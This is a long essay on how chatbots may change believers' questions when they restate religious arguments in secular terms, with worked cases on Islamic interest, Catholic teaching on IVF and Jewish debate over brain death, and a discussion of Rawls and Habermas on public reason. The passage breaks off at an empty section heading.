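# Framing effects when AI restates religious arguments in secular ethical vocabulary

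## What it means to restate a religious argument in secular terms

A framing effect is a change in people's judgments caused by a change in wording. Psychologists and political scientists have studied such effects for decades, mostly in choices about risk and public policy. Chatbots provide a new setting for this research because believers can now ask a language model to explain their own religion's teachings. The explanation may use terms such as rights, harms, autonomy or welfare, regardless of the terms the religion itself uses. This could change what the believer thinks is left to ask.

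Suppose a young Catholic woman wants to understand why her church forbids sex before marriage, and she asks a chatbot. The chatbot replies that the rule protects people from emotional harm, unplanned pregnancy, and pressure to do things they haven't freely consented to. All of this may be true, and a priest might well mention some of it. But the main reason the Catholic Church gives is that sexual union belongs to marriage, in which a man and a woman give themselves to each other for life and remain open to having children.

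The chatbot's reply naturally raises the question of whether sex is acceptable if both people are willing and careful and nobody gets hurt. That question matters little in the church's reasoning, because the couple would still be unmarried. The church's reasoning depends on what makes two people married, which medieval canon lawyers debated at length. Some held that the exchange of consent was enough, and others that consummation completed the marriage. In the chatbot's reply, "consent" means consent to an act, whereas in canon law it means consent to a marriage.

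A *religious argument* is an argument whose premises or rules of inference draw on a tradition's scripture, law, authorities, practices or account of God and the world. The Catholic argument is religious even when nobody cites a verse, because its premise about marriage comes from the church's account of how God made human beings. The *ground* of a teaching is the reason the tradition itself gives for it, which for the Catholic rule is the nature of marriage. A benefit that the teaching may also bring, such as fewer unplanned pregnancies, is not its ground. A *restatement* is a new wording of an argument, offered as a clarification of it rather than a rival to it. *Secular ethical vocabulary* is the language of rights, harms, autonomy and welfare, which a speaker can use without any religious premise.

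*Adherents* are people who belong to a tradition and treat its arguments as relevant to their own conduct. A *live question* is one that adherents treat as unsettled and whose answer would change the argument's conclusion. Historians may be unsure when a rule first appeared in writing, but that question is not live if nothing in the argument depends on the date. Nor is the question of whether God exists live for a believer who has already settled it, even if the whole argument depends on the answer.

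Vocabulary alone does not show whether a secular restatement has replaced a religious argument's reasons; one also has to know what reasons the tradition gives. Catholic theologians have long held that reason can reach a good deal of morality without revelation, and Maimonides, the twelfth-century Jewish philosopher, explained the dietary laws partly by saying that the forbidden foods are unwholesome. Someone who restates his argument in terms of health is therefore keeping one of his own reasons.

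### Summaries, criticisms and appeals to outsiders

Summarising is the most familiar of the practices that resemble restating an argument. Readers know that a summary is shorter than its original, so if a step is missing, they assume the full version contains it. A restatement can be as long as the original or longer, and it can include a reason that the original never did. The chatbot's reply to the Catholic woman is not a summary of the church's argument, because someone could expand it to ten pages without arriving at the Catholic account of marriage.

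Critics usually make clear that they are giving their own view. When a philosopher writes that the Catholic rule is defensible only so far as it prevents harm, a Catholic reader can recognize this as the philosopher's opinion and answer it. If a restatement replaces the rule's religious ground with harm prevention, the believer reads much the same claim without any sign that it is criticism, and she may mistake it for her own church's teaching.

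Restating an argument is harder to distinguish from persuading outsiders, because the words may be identical. A bishop testifying to a parliamentary committee about sex education might talk only about pregnancy rates and coercion, since members who do not share his faith can weigh those. He has chosen these reasons to suit his audience and has not claimed that they are why the church teaches what it does. If a parishioner asked him about the teaching, he would presumably give a different answer. The trouble starts when believers are given reasons chosen for outsiders as an explanation of their own beliefs.

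### Equivalence framing and emphasis framing

Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, distinguished two effects that researchers had often treated as one. One is *equivalence framing*, in which people respond differently to two logically equivalent wordings. In the standard example, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% took the certain option. Another group chose between the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 78% took the gamble.

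In *emphasis framing*, a speaker makes some considerations more prominent than others, and listeners base their opinions on the prominent ones. In one of Druckman's cases, people's opinions about a Ku Klux Klan rally can depend on whether they hear about it as a matter of free speech or of public safety. Those are different facts about the rally, and neither follows from the other. In *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, Brugman (2025) gives the example of a politician presenting homelessness as a violation of children's right to safe housing or as a cost to emergency services. According to Brugman, about nine in ten of the frames tested in political communication experiments are emphasis frames.

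A secular restatement of a religious argument is nearly always an emphasis frame, because it is rarely logically equivalent to the original. Two statements are logically equivalent when they are true in exactly the same situations. If a chatbot replaces the catechism's "fornication" with "sex between an unmarried man and an unmarried woman", the description still covers the same acts. If it replaces the church's reason, "because they are not married", with "because someone may get hurt", the new reason covers different acts. An unmarried couple may do each other no harm, and a married couple may make each other miserable. Someone who reasons from harm will therefore judge these couples differently from someone who reasons from marriage, even if both started by endorsing the same rule.

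The term "emphasis framing" may even understate the change in some restatements. Druckman had in mind speakers who choose among considerations that are already potentially relevant. A restatement can instead supply a consideration that, within the tradition, is only a side benefit or not a reason at all. The believer then has a different argument for the same conclusion.

A change of that sort can be hard to notice because the conclusion may stay the same. Druckman describes work by the political scientists Donald Kinder and Lynn Sanders on white Americans' views of affirmative action. Respondents opposed the policy whether it was described as an undeserved advantage or as reverse discrimination, but on different grounds. Their opposition rested largely on racial considerations, including prejudice, when they read about an undeserved advantage, and largely on how much they thought the policy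 threatened their own interests when they read about reverse discrimination. A pollster who recorded only approval and disapproval would have missed this. In the same way, a believer might still accept her church's rule after reading a secular restatement of it, but for a reason that leaves her with different doubts.

A believer who asks about harm after reading an argument about harm is following the argument in front of her, which need not be irrational. The people in the disease experiment, by contrast, look irrational because an arbitrary feature of the wording seems to have decided their choice. Druckman concluded that citizens, on the whole, use frames competently. If there was a mistake, the chatbot made it earlier by offering a different argument as a clarification of hers.

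The same feature makes emphasis framing hard to study. Two emphasis frames differ in content, so people who respond differently to them may be reacting to new information rather than to its presentation. For related reasons, some researchers have called for the field to drop emphasis frames altogether. Equivalence frames are not entirely free of the problem. As Brugman points out, a speaker who says that two-thirds of voters support a policy, rather than that one-third do not, hints at her own view. If an AI always explains users' religious rules by their effects on welfare, users might likewise infer that these effects are what count, regardless of what any particular explanation contains.

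### Three ethics, five foundations and a dispute about harm

Judging whether a restatement has moved an argument from one moral vocabulary to another requires a way to tell the vocabularies apart. The anthropologist Richard Shweder proposed *three ethics* after spending time in India, where he found that people moralised about much more than harm and individual rights. The ethic of autonomy concerns individuals' interests and rights, the ethic of community concerns their duties and roles in families and other groups, and the ethic of divinity concerns sacred order and purity. All three can bear on the Catholic woman's question. A friend might tell her, "He has no right to pressure you, and you could get hurt" (autonomy). Her aunt might say, "Your parents raised you to marry first, and you owe them that" (community). Her priest might quote St Paul, "Your body is a temple of the Holy Spirit"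 (divinity). One person could sincerely say all of these in a single conversation.

Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists built on this division in their theory of *moral foundations*, which usually lists five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (or purity). They trace each foundation to a recurrent human need. According to *Do Binding Moral Foundations Predict a Hypothetical Moral Behavior?* (2025), care comes from the need to protect children and loyalty from the need to belong to groups. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) match the foundations to the earlier division. Care and fairness, which psychologists call the individualizing foundations, correspond to autonomy. The other three are called the binding foundations. Loyalty and authority usually correspond to community, though authority also has ties to divinity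 through tradition and religious hierarchy. Sanctity, with its concern for purity, is the closest match to divinity.

Researchers measure these leanings with questionnaires. In one, respondents say how relevant "whether or not someone suffered emotionally" is to a moral judgment. In another, they say how often an action is wrong if it opposes religious authority. Secular ethical vocabulary overlaps heavily with the ethic of autonomy, so these questionnaires are useful for detecting that vocabulary, but they don't test whether an argument is religious. For example, a preacher who says that God commands care for the poor will score on care, but the score won't reflect the appeal to God.

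Psychologists also disagree about whether the foundations are real divisions of the mind. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2018) argue that all moral judgment depends on perceived harm, which they define as an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable victim. In their opening example, people who read that a man intentionally "gished" a little girl, who cried, judge him at once without knowing what the made-up verb means. On their view, the foundations label varieties of value as genres label varieties of music, and conservatives moralise chastity because they see its violation as harmful. Their account allows the damage to be spiritual defilement and the harmful agent to be a god.

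Haidt, Graham and Ditto, writing on the blog of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, had objected to earlier statements of this theory. They accept that judgments of harm are more common than other moral judgments, certainly in Western cultures. But they complain that the theory's defenders announce that all morality is harm and then test the much weaker claim that harm is central to it. They also argue that if impurity counts as harm to the soul and disrespect as harm to authority, the theory must still explain why people see harm in such different places. The commentary *Moral Content Is Varied* discusses a related worry. The claim that immoral acts always involve perceived harm can be tested if it is presented as a discovery, but not if immoral acts are defined that way.

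Recent evidence has not settled the dispute. In *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026) report twelve studies in which people's assumptions about who is especially vulnerable predicted their moral judgments. These assumptions usually explained the link between ideology and judgment better than the moral foundations did. "The Divine" was one of the four clusters of possible victims. By contrast, *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization* (2026) finds support for distinctions between kinds of moral norm, such as harm, fairness and loyalty, though it describes the evidence for a five-part model as mixed.

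A chatbot that restates talk of defilement as talk of harm may change the believer's claim, even if Schein and Gray are right that the believer was talking about harm all along. Their "harm" can include damage to a soul, while secular ethical vocabulary covers only damage that one can describe without a religious premise. "Sex before marriage wounds the soul" and "sex before marriage can cause distress" are both claims about harm. A survey of couples could count against the second, but it is hard to see how it could count against the first.

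### The three links

The claim that language models change what believers ask by restating their arguments in secular terms depends on three conditions: models must tend to use secular ethical vocabulary, their restatements must alter the arguments, and the altered arguments must change which questions believers consider worth asking. No known study examines all three together, so the evidence for each has to come from a different source.

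Evidence that models lean towards secular vocabulary has to come from measuring what they write, because the effect of their training is not obvious in advance. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet. In *post-training*, its makers then train it towards the kinds of answer they prefer, often with the help of human ratings. Either stage could tilt its moral vocabulary. Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that the early models they tested mostly scored closest to politically conservative people. Measurements of religious content are more relevant. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) found that most models' mean ratings for such content were close to 0.1 on questions about everyday ethical decisions. But a model that leaves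 religion out of advice about a quarrel with a neighbour might still include it when a Catholic asks about Catholic teaching, and counting words cannot establish that an argument has changed.

That requires comparing arguments. Philosophers can examine whether a religious reason has a secular equivalent and, if not, what is lost. Historical cases show what happened to particular questions when theologians, jurists or activists changed the terms, but these people had their own purposes and pressures, which may have changed the questions more than the new words did. Rewriting tests, in which a researcher gives a model a text and compares the output with the original, come closest to the behaviour at issue. They will show that a reason has been lost only if somebody checks for it. A test that scores the general tone or values of the two texts could pass the chatbot's answer about sex before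 marriage, since it endorses the same rule.

Finding out what adherents do with an altered argument requires experiments on people and reports from actual use. Druckman distinguishes frames in communication, the words a speaker chooses, from frames in thought, what a listener considers relevant. A believer can encounter the first without adopting the second, since she may know her catechism well enough to notice the substitution and ignore it. Experiments can show cause and effect by assigning wordings at random, but they reveal little about the questions that matter to adherents if the participants do not belong to the tradition or if the researcher records only whether they agree with a conclusion. Reports from religious communities that use chatbots involve the right people asking about things that matter to them, but cannot show what those people would have asked after reading a different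 answer.

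## How a change of words changes the question: interest, IVF and brain death

A restatement can change what believers ask only if the new wording makes different questions relevant. We can find out whether that can happen, without a chatbot or an experiment, by comparing a religious argument with a secular version of it and seeing which questions would change the conclusion of each. Islamic law on interest, Catholic teaching on IVF and the dispute in Jewish law over brain death all allow this comparison because religious authorities have set out their reasons in writing. The secular versions here are illustrations, worded to be fair and not written by a language model.

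### A loan and a sale at the same price

The Qur'an condemns *ribā*. English translators often rendered the word as "usury", and El-Gamal (2003), in *"Interest" and the Paradox of Contemporary Islamic Law and Finance*, notes that "interest" took its place with the rise of Islamic economics. Most jurists today would argue roughly as follows:

1. God has permitted trade and forbidden ribā (Qur'an 2:275).
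2. Any increase that a lender stipulates on a loan is ribā.
3. Profit belongs to whoever bears the liability for loss, according to a saying of the Prophet.
4. Someone who lends 1,000 on condition of getting back 1,040 takes an increase on a loan. Someone who buys goods, owns them and resells them at a profit is trading.
5. So a Muslim may make the sale but not the loan.

Akram (2022) describes the second premise as the established opinion of jurists, based on the work of classical scholars who understood ribā as the opposite of sale.

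Suppose a woman wants a scooter that costs 1,000. A conventional bank lends her the money, and she owes 1,040 in a year. An Islamic bank buys the scooter for 1,000 and sells it to her for 1,040, also due in a year. This is a cost-plus sale, or *murābaḥa*. If she pays on time, she gets the same scooter for the same amount either way.

An illustrative secular restatement of the ban might read:

> Islam forbids interest because lenders can use it to exploit people in need. The rule protects borrowers from unfair terms and from debts they cannot escape.

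People who take this as the explanation will ask whether 40 is a fair charge, whether the woman understood the terms and whether she can afford the payments. The answers will be the same for the loan and the sale, so they may well conclude that the Islamic bank is playing with words.

A jurist will want to know whether the bank ever really owned the scooter, and who would have borne the loss if a thief had taken it before the resale. El-Gamal quotes Muhammad Taqi Usmani, a Pakistani jurist who has served on the religious boards of many Islamic banks, on the steps required when the customer does the shopping herself. She must take delivery as the bank's agent, tell the bank she has done so, and offer to buy the scooter. The scooter and its risks become hers only when the bank accepts. Usmani calls murābaḥa "a border-line transaction" because a small departure from the procedure can turn it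 into forbidden lending.

Jurists also argue about customers who need cash rather than a scooter. In *tawarruq*, the bank buys a commodity and sells it to the customer at a higher price, payable later. She immediately sells it to someone else at the current price, which leaves her with cash now and a larger debt later. A minority opinion in the Hanbali school of Sunni law permits this, although a saying of the Prophet explicitly forbids the simpler version, in which the goods go straight back to the first seller. Jurists still disagree about whether the third party makes a difference, a question that would not come up if they asked whether the borrower suffers.

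El-Gamal thinks much of this is empty. The bank can own the goods for a very short time, and HSBC told customers of its Islamic car finance that there was no particular reason for it to cost more or less than a conventional loan. American bank regulators, who had their own reasons to care about economic substance, called murābaḥa "functionally equivalent" to secured lending. But the complaint that two such dealings amount to the same thing already appears in the Qur'an. In the verse about ribā, opponents protest that trade is just like ribā, and are told that God has permitted trade and forbidden ribā. Part of El-Gamal's own objection is that jurists apply their requirement of risk in a trivial way, which is still an argument about risk and ownership.

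However, the exploitation reading also appears within Islamic scholarship. The Egyptian reformer Muhammad Abduh contrasted ribā with giving someone money to invest in return for a known profit, in words that Rashid Rida published in 1906 and later jurists repeated. He argued that the two cannot have the same legal status because the investment benefits both sides, whereas ribā harms one person "for no fault other than being in need" and benefits another through greed. Other modern scholars narrowed the Qur'an's strict prohibition in different ways, for example by limiting it to interest on loans for consumption or to compound interest.

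In 1989 Muhammad Sayyid Tantawi, then Grand Mufti of Egypt, issued a fatwa (a legal opinion) approving fixed returns on government investment bonds and savings accounts. A newspaper report that October, *Islamic loans allowed*, attributed the ruling to his view that many modern banking practices exploit no one and benefit everyone. This makes him appear to reason from harm alone. His fuller argument, which El-Gamal draws from a later book and a similar 2002 fatwa, is more legal. Tantawi accepted that interest on a loan is ribā but denied that a bank deposit is a loan. He held that depositors appoint the bank as their agent to invest for them, and that no text in the Qur'an or the Prophet's example forbids fixing the profit in advance. He then appealed to benefit, arguing that in an age of dishonesty a fixed return protects depositors from agents who would hide profits.

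The council of the Islamic Jurisprudence Academy, whose members come from many Muslim countries, answered the 2002 fatwa in January 2003. It said that depositors are lenders, that banks lend the depositors' money out again at interest, and that even true partners must divide the actual profits rather than promise one of them a percentage of the capital. Tantawi and his critics were therefore arguing about what kind of contract a deposit is, a question the newspaper's summary had already left out.

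### IVF when no embryo dies

The main Catholic text on IVF is the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Instruction on Respect for Human Life in its Origin* (1987), which Catholics usually call *Donum vitae*. The Congregation was the Vatican office in charge of doctrine. Its argument about a married couple who use their own eggs and sperm is roughly this:

1. God has joined two meanings in the sexual act of husband and wife, their union and its openness to new life, and human beings may not separate them.
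2. A child should therefore be the fruit of such an act.
3. In IVF, conception results from a technician's work and not from the act.
4. A human embryo deserves the respect due to a person from conception, and IVF as clinics usually practise it destroys embryos.
5. So IVF is wrong even between spouses, and the usual practice is wrong for a further reason.

A restatement in terms of harm and rights, again an illustration, might say:

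The Catholic Church opposes IVF because clinics usually create more embryos than they transfer, and the Church regards the discarded embryos as human beings with a right to life.

Everything in it is true, and the Congregation does give this reason. But a couple who read it could sensibly ask a clinic to fertilise one egg at a time and transfer whatever embryo results. If the clinic agreed, they would have met the only objection they had heard.

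The Congregation considered almost exactly this proposal. It described a "simple case" in which the procedure involves neither the destruction of embryos nor masturbation to obtain the sperm, and concluded that it "remains a technique which is morally illicit". That conclusion doesn't depend on the fourth premise, since the other three are enough. Making the technique safer therefore resolves the objection as restated, but not most of the original argument.

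Catholics who accept the argument can still disagree about whether a given procedure assists the sexual act or replaces it. The Congregation allows medical help that makes the act easier or helps it achieve its purpose. Catholic theologians have disagreed, for instance, about a procedure in which doctors place eggs and sperm together in the fallopian tube, so that fertilisation happens inside the woman's body. A couple who had read only about discarded embryos would not see why, because the procedure creates no embryos outside the body.

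*Donum vitae* itself appeals to rights and dignity throughout. The Congregation writes that a child has a right to be the fruit of his parents' act of love, and that marriage gives spouses no right to a child. It also insists that parents must accept every child born through IVF as a gift and bring that child up with love. It objects to how the parents bring the child into existence, whether or not the child later suffers.

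Secular wording can preserve the point of the Catholic argument. Someone could say that children should come from their parents' act of love rather than from a technician's work. This doesn't mention God, but it still leads to the question of whether a procedure assists or replaces the act. It is harder to say whether it keeps everything a Catholic means.

People can arrive at the embryo version without being hostile to religion. *Dignitas Personae* (2008), which the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith wrote to update the earlier teaching, opens with the dignity of every human being "from conception to natural death" and calls this a fundamental principle. A hurried reader could mistake this principle for the whole case against IVF.

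### Brain death and the donor's consent

In Jewish law, or halakhah, saving a life takes priority over almost every other commandment, but nobody may kill one person to save another. Both rules apply to heart transplants. The donor is typically a patient whose brain has stopped working but whose heart still beats because a ventilator supplies oxygen. Whether a surgeon may take his heart to save someone else depends on whether he is already dead, because removing it while he is alive would kill him.

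Modern rabbis who debate brain death argue over Yoma 85a, a Talmudic passage written long before ventilators existed. It concerns a building that has collapsed on a day when Jewish law restricts digging. Rescuers may clear the rubble to find out whether a victim is alive, and the passage discusses how much of him they must uncover. Talmudology's *Yoma 85a ~ Brain Death* translates the answer as far as the nose. The Hebrew text also includes the view that they must dig as far as the heart.

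The ruling in the Chief Rabbinate Council's *Heart Transplants in Israel* (1986) rests on these steps:

1. A person whose breathing has stopped for good is dead (Yoma 85a, as the rabbi Moses Sofer read it).
2. The brain stem controls breathing, so its total and irreversible destruction proves that breathing has stopped for good, even if a machine is moving air in and out.
3. Doctors can establish that this has happened.
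4. So surgeons may take the heart of an accident victim in this state, under strict conditions.

The conditions included an electrical test of the brain stem's response to sound, at least twelve hours without breathing or brain-stem activity, a representative of the Rabbinate on the medical team, and written consent from the donor or his family. The Council had reason to be careful. It recalled that seventeen years earlier, when the first heart transplants took place abroad, Rabbi Moshe Feinstein and Chief Rabbi Unterman had called the operation a murder of both donor and recipient.

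Opponents reject the first premise. Rabbi Auerbach, whose authority reached well beyond his own strictly Orthodox community, held that death comes only when the heart stops, according to JTA's *Doctors Try to Convince Rabbi Death Occurs when Brain Fails*. Zemer, in *Death and euthanasia in Jewish law*, quotes opponents who require brain death as well as the absence of breathing, heart function and pulse.

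Notes published with the ruling explain how its supporters read the Talmud. A later rabbi in the passage, Rav Papa, confines the disagreement to rescuers who dig from the feet upwards. Those who start at the head need only check the nose, so breath alone settles whether the person is alive. The notes also cite an ancient comparison between the movements of a beheaded body and the twitching of a lizard's severed tail, which suggests that a beating heart need not mean life. An opponent can reply that breath was only the sign rescuers could check, and that the hearts of people who had stopped breathing would have stopped too. Breathing is also not identical to respiration, and Nevins (2021), in *Contemporary Criteria for the Declaration of Death*, added a note to his original paper because he had used "respiration" and "breathing" interchangeably. A patient on a ventilator makes no effort to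 breathe, but oxygen still reaches his blood.

Someone restating the Jewish position in terms of autonomy might write:

> Judaism values saving lives and respects each person's right to decide what happens to their body. Organ donation is acceptable if the donor freely agreed to it, and relatives should honour that choice.

This version draws attention to whether the donor signed a card, whether he understood it and whether his relatives know what he wanted. All of that was reasonably clear in the case of Avi Cohen, an Israeli footballer who had strongly advocated organ donation. After a road accident left him brain-dead, his relatives began to discuss donation with the hospital, and the Sephardi chief rabbi told them it would be a *mitzvah*, a religious good deed. BioEdge reports that other rabbis then persuaded the family that only cardiac death was acceptable, and the donation did not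 go ahead.

An editorial in the *Jerusalem Post* called the rabbis' intervention "morally despicable". The anger is easy to understand if the question was whose wishes should prevail. But for the rabbis who intervened, Cohen's wishes could not settle the matter. A man who agrees to give his heart after he dies has not agreed to let a surgeon kill him, and even if he had, Jewish law would forbid it.

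Other real restatements have hidden the same dispute without mentioning consent. In 1986, JTA's *Chief Rabbinate Ruling Clears Way for Heart Transplant Operations* reported that the rabbis had apparently accepted the medical definition of death. But the Rabbinate's Council took its definition from the Talmud and used medicine to prove that a patient met it. If doctors later decided that permanent unconsciousness counted as death, a rabbi who had adopted their definition would have to accept the change, but one who defines death by breathing would not.

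*Challenges in Organ Transplantation*, a medical review, goes further and claims that all religions agree that brain death is death. *The Halakhic Heartbeat at the Edge of Life* begins its account of halakhah by saying that opinion is divided. According to that article, Israel's 2008 law on the subject recognises death by either the brain or the heart standard and makes room for people who hold that only the heart counts. The state therefore doesn't have to choose between the rabbis' positions, but a dying patient's family still does.

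### Supposing the harm away

All three comparisons suggest a way to test a restatement. A reader can identify the secular reason it gives, imagine a case in which that reason no longer applies but everything else stays the same, and find out how the tradition's own authorities would rule. If their ruling would not change, that reason cannot be the whole basis for it.

A prosperous company might borrow at 4%, understand the terms and make a good profit with the money. No one has exploited it, but the Islamic Jurisprudence Academy would still call the interest ribā. For IVF, the Congregation assumed for the sake of argument that the embryos were safe, and still ruled against the procedure. A rabbi who believes that a brain-dead organ donor is alive will forbid the operation even if the donor was well informed and consented in writing, and the family agrees.

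The test is also useful in reverse, keeping the harm and removing the tradition's ground for objecting. HSBC's religious advisers held that a murābaḥa seller and buyer may agree on any rate of profit. A scooter sold on painfully expensive terms may therefore be a bad bargain without being ribā, although other Islamic rules, such as those against deception, might apply. Transplants are an even clearer case. According to *Emergence of an Israel faith-based community organization facilitating live donor kidney transplantation*, even the most stringent rabbis permit the use of organs once the donor's heart has stopped, and almost all rabbinic authorities encourage people to donate a kidney while alive. These rabbis' objection to taking organs after brain death therefore depends on their judgment that the patient is still alive, rather than on a general objection to giving away parts of the body.

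### What the restatements did to the arguments

The restatement about interest treated a benefit of the ban as its ground. A classical jurist can welcome the ban's protection of the poor from ruinous debt, and may even see that protection as part of God's wisdom in imposing the ban. But he doesn't decide whether a contract is ribā by measuring how much protection it gives. If protection is treated as the ground, every harmless loan looks like an exception that the jurists overlooked.

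The restatement of the IVF argument left out the premise about the sexual act. The Congregation does object to the destruction of embryos, so a Catholic who checked each sentence of the restatement against *Donum vitae* would find nothing to correct. She would notice the omission only if she started from *Donum vitae* and looked for each of its premises in the restatement. Outsiders are least likely to share the omitted premise, which gives a writer who wants to be widely understood a reason to leave it out.

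A restatement can also change what counts as a counterexample. A company that profits from its loan is a good counterexample to the claim that interest exploits borrowers, but it does not count against the view that a lender may not stipulate an increase. To persuade someone who holds that view, one would have to show that the contract is not really a loan, as Tantawi tried to do with deposits, or that he has misread the texts.

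Facts can still matter to religious arguments. Israeli doctors tried to persuade Auerbach with an experiment in which they kept a sheep's heart beating artificially while performing a Caesarean section. They reasoned that if a heart can work after death, its stopping does not necessarily mark the moment of death. The experiment challenged Auerbach's own criterion on factual grounds. My Jewish Learning's *Ultra Orthodoxy and Organ Donation* describes another attempt to work within his terms. He required a wait of thirty seconds after removal from the respirator, which some surgeons would accept and others considered irrelevant to brain death. A survey showing that donors' families were glad of their decision would have been irrelevant to his question.

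The person entitled to answer the question may change along with the evidence. If ribā is exploitation, an economist can say whether a loan involves it, and so perhaps can the borrower. If the objection to IVF is that embryos are lost, the couple should ask an embryologist. If organ donation depends on consent, the donor decides. The Chief Rabbinate Council relied heavily on doctors in 1986 but kept the ruling for itself and wanted its own representative present when the team declared a donor dead. When it considered the new law, the Chief Rabbinate Council (2009) again began by surveying developments in establishing death and then gave its own decision. A believer who used to take such a question to her rabbi may stop doing so after reading a restatement about consent, simply because it no longer looks like a question for a rabbi.

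### Where the test gives no clear answer

A conclusion can survive the loss of one of its genuine grounds if another supports it. The test shows that embryo deaths are not the whole of the Catholic case against IVF. They are still part of it, since the Congregation condemns the destruction of embryos in its own right. Jewish law offers another example. The notes to the 1986 ruling say that accident victims who meet its criteria are at least fatally injured under halakhah, even if they are not dead, and that some rabbis treat this as a further reason to permit a transplant. Disproving the argument from breathing would therefore not necessarily change those rabbis' conclusion.

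A rule's purpose is also distinct from the conditions under which it applies. A speed limit outside a school exists to protect children, but it binds drivers even at three in the morning, when no children are around. Muslim jurists draw a similar distinction between the wisdom behind a rule and the feature of a case that makes the rule apply. A believer might therefore hold that God forbade interest to prevent exploitation, and also that the ban covers loans that exploit nobody. The restatement would correctly explain to her why the rule exists, and would mislead her only if she used it to decide which loans are allowed.

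Similarly, the Chief Rabbinate Council would not permit a transplant without consent, but consent does not determine whether the donor is dead. The notes explain the consent requirement in plainly secular ethical vocabulary, as protecting a person's right to decide what happens to his body. They add that if a family's refusal conflicts with halakhah, the rabbi should try to persuade the family to follow halakhah. *Donum vitae* also requires parents' consent to treat an embryo, but gives them no power to consent to experiments on it that are not meant to heal it.

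The test works only if we can imagine someone breaking the rule without causing the harm. This is easy when harm means hardship or death. But on the broad definition that Schein and Gray defend, harm can include an affront to God or to a child's dignity, which is present whenever someone breaks the rule. A restatement in terms of harm will then always pass the test, whether or not it is accurate.

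The most serious difficulty with the test is that it requires an answer from "the tradition", and there may be more than one when adherents disagree about the ground. A follower of Abduh will conclude that the ban does not cover a fixed return that harms nobody, while the Islamic Jurisprudence Academy will conclude that it does. Anyone who scores the restatement against the Academy's answer therefore takes the Academy's side in a dispute among Muslims. Going back to the classical jurists does not solve the problem. They agreed that ribā is forbidden, but Nomani's *The Interpretative Debate of the Classical Islamic Jurists on Riba (Usury)* shows that they disagreed about how to interpret it, and that those who wrote on legal method located ribā in sales and extended it to loans only by analogy.

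Catholics have a single teaching office, so their official ground is easier to identify, but not all Catholics accept it. According to *The reception of the Instruction Donum vitae*, many respondents agreed with protecting embryos and rejecting donor sperm and eggs, but objected to the ban on IVF between spouses. For them, it may still matter whether a clinic can avoid destroying embryos.

In the Jewish case, the same restatement can be nearly harmless or badly misleading, depending on whose ruling the reader follows. If a family accepts the Chief Rabbinate's criteria and the medical team has said the patient meets them, the family may have little left to decide except whether to consent. A family that follows Auerbach first has to settle whether the patient has died.

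Believers may also need to know that scholars disagree before they can decide what they are allowed to do. In *Investment certificates*, Egypt's official fatwa office, Dar Al-Ifta, tells an enquirer that scholars agree in forbidding ribā but differ over banking, and that a person facing a disputed matter may follow any scholar who permits it. Usmani, answering a questioner troubled by the 2002 fatwa, began by denying that the Azhar institute that issued it still had very competent scholars. A Muslim with money to deposit has to choose between these two answers, and she cannot do so if she has read only that Islam forbids interest because it exploits the poor.

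## Whether religious reasons can be translated without loss

The secular versions of the arguments about interest, IVF and brain death each left out or replaced something that affected the conclusion. A more careful writer might have kept it, but some philosophers and theologians think that even the most careful secular translation of a religious reason loses part of its meaning. Much of the debate comes from people interested in democracy, who wanted to know how believers should speak when they ask the state to make a law.

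### Rules for parliaments and courts

The American political philosopher John Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, argued roughly as follows:

1. In a free society, reasonable people will go on disagreeing about religion and about how to live.
2. Laws bind everyone, and citizens make them together as free and equal people.
3. Citizens use political power properly only if they sincerely think their reasons are sufficient, and also think that others might reasonably accept them.
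4. They cannot reasonably expect others to accept reasons that depend on a religion those others do not share.
5. So when they settle constitutional questions and matters of basic justice, they should rely on political values that people of different faiths can share.

Under Rawls's *proviso*, believers may bring religious arguments into political debate at any time, as long as proper political reasons for the same policy follow "in due course".

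Rawls's proviso, as he worded it, requires people who give religious reasons in political debate to add public reasons, not really to translate the religious ones. A bishop who opposes a gambling bill because greed is a sin can satisfy the proviso by adding that gambling ruins families. The second reason does not have to mean the same as the first, so leaving out sin is not a flaw in it.

Rawls illustrated his third step with Michael Servetus, whom the authorities in Calvin's Geneva burned for heresy in 1553. Servetus could understand why Calvin wanted to burn him, but Calvin had no reason that Servetus could reasonably accept as a free and equal citizen. A chatbot asked to explain a doctrine only has to provide the kind of understanding Servetus had, so it can explain Calvin's reasons without finding any that Servetus would accept.

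Rawls also distinguished public reason from secular reason. He defined secular reason as reasoning from a comprehensive nonreligious doctrine, such as utilitarianism, and gave such doctrines the same standing as religion. Replacing a theological premise with a utilitarian one therefore brings an argument no closer to public reason. Catholic ideas of the common good and solidarity, however, can count as public reason if they are expressed in terms of political values.

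The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas agreed that laws need reasons accessible to everyone, but he thought Rawls asked too much of ordinary believers. In *Religion in the Public Sphere* (2006), he proposed an institutional *translation proviso*. Citizens may argue in religious language even if they can't find a secular equivalent. But only secular reasons count in parliaments, courts, ministries and administrations, and Habermas would let a parliament's presiding officer strike religious justifications from the record. In a lecture version of the essay, he defended this limit by arguing that majority rule becomes repression if the majority refuses to offer reasons that the losing minority can follow and judge by its own standards.

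Habermas wanted translators to preserve what the religious language had expressed, so any loss of meaning is a bigger problem for him than for Rawls. He thought religious traditions were especially good at expressing moral intuitions about vulnerable forms of communal life, and that a secular society might lose these intuitions if it stopped listening to those traditions.

Neither rule governs how believers reason among themselves. Rawls applied his to judges, officials and candidates, and to citizens when they think as legislators would. He excluded media of any kind and what he called the background culture, where associations carry on their internal life. A Catholic who asks why her church forbids sex before marriage is not proposing a law, and neither is a rabbi deciding whether a patient is dead.

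A chatbot used by people of every religion can treat religions equally by describing each of them accurately, which will often require religious terms. Someone might object that it should be as neutral as the state, and that secular terms are the neutral ones. But the state has to be neutral because it can force people to obey, and an explanation of Catholic teaching doesn't force anyone to do anything.

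### The image of God, and sin

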